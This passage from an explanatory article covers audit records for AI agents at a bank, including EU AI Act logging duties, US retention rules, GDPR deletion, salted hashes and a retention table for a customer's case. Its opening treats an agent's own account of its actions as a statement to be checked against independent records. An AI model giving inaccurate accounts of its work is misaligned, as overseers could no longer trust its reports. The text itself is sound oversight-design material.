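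The agent's account is still worth keeping because it can help an investigator find the right step. The record should label it as the agent's statement and take the facts from other sources. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each service to record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports. They acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems collude. At Ana's bank, one firm runs every system involved, which is a good reason to keep the latest hash with someone outside that firm.

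### How long firms must keep records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. These duties apply from December 2027. In Ana's case, they would cover the agent's work on her credit limit but not on her refund.

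The Act does not require answers to all seven questions. Only systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, must log who verified a result. A credit agent's logs could therefore comply with Article 12 without showing who approved an increase.

Other laws often require longer periods. EU anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep transaction records for five years after the customer relationship ends. In the US, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers, to keep many transaction and account records for six years and business communications for three. Since 2023, the rule has allowed them to store electronic records in an editable system if an audit trail preserves every change and deletion, including when it was made and, where applicable, who made it.

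Neither the SEC nor FINRA has set retention rules specifically for AI, according to *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (PYMNTS, 2026), which reports on a panel that a compliance technology firm organised. The panelists said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. An agent's message to a client about a trade is therefore a business communication like any other. It is less clear whether a firm must keep the prompts and discarded drafts that led to the message.

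HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. If an agent opens a patient's file, the log should include that access, just as it would a nurse's. HIPAA requires firms to keep certain compliance documents for six years but sets no explicit period for access logs. State laws mostly determine how long providers must keep the medical records themselves.

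### Privacy and deletion

A full record of Ana's case contains her message, address and income, and perhaps some of Ben's purchases. If the bank copies all this into an audit store, the data can leak from there as well as from the CRM, and often more people can read the audit store. The GDPR's limits on personal data also apply to this copy, and the bank has to delete the data once it no longer needs them.

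Customers can also ask for deletion, with some exceptions. Ana can't make the bank erase the record of her refund while the law requires the bank to keep it, or while the bank needs it to defend a legal claim. These exceptions don't automatically cover everything the model read. The bank may have to keep the payment record for years but have no good reason to keep the whole conversation that long.

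Records can also protect privacy. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his data. The CJEU held that he had a right to know the dates and purposes of those lookups, but generally not the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights and the bank took the employees' own rights into account. Ben could use the same right to ask when and why the agent read his data, and the bank can answer only if it recorded the reads.

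The most useful compromise is to store the audit record separately from the content. The audit record holds identifiers, times, the policy version, the approver and a hash of the content, while the messages and documents have stricter access controls and their own deletion dates. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend separate storage for sensitive content, as Greptime explains, and Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering only a hash of a conversation. For similar reasons, Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or hash of an access token instead of the token.

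A plain hash can reveal short pieces of data. There are only a million possible amounts from €0.01 to €10,000, so a computer can hash them all in about a second and find the match. To prevent this, the bank can add a long random number, called a salt, to the content before hashing it, and store the salt with the content. When the bank deletes both, the hash chain remains intact, but nobody can test guesses against the hash. The bank can also encrypt each customer's content with a separate key and destroy the key when the content is due for deletion, which makes copies in old backups unreadable too.

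The bank could then set different periods for different parts of Ana's case:

| Part of the record | Who can read it | How long the bank keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, times, policy version, approver and hashes | Auditors and compliance staff | As long as the rules on the underlying transaction or decision require |
| The two €180 charges | Auditors and staff on the case | As long as the rules on payment records require |
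| The full conversation and the model's inputs and outputs | A few investigators | Until complaints are unlikely, and at least six months for credit decisions |
| Ben's unrelated purchases | Nobody | The bank doesn't copy them |

After the bank deletes the conversation, an auditor can establish that the agent changed Ana's address under Jonas's authority, but not whether Ana confirmed the new address. If she confirmed it by pressing a button in the banking app, the bank can keep that event in the audit record and delete the rest of the conversation on time.
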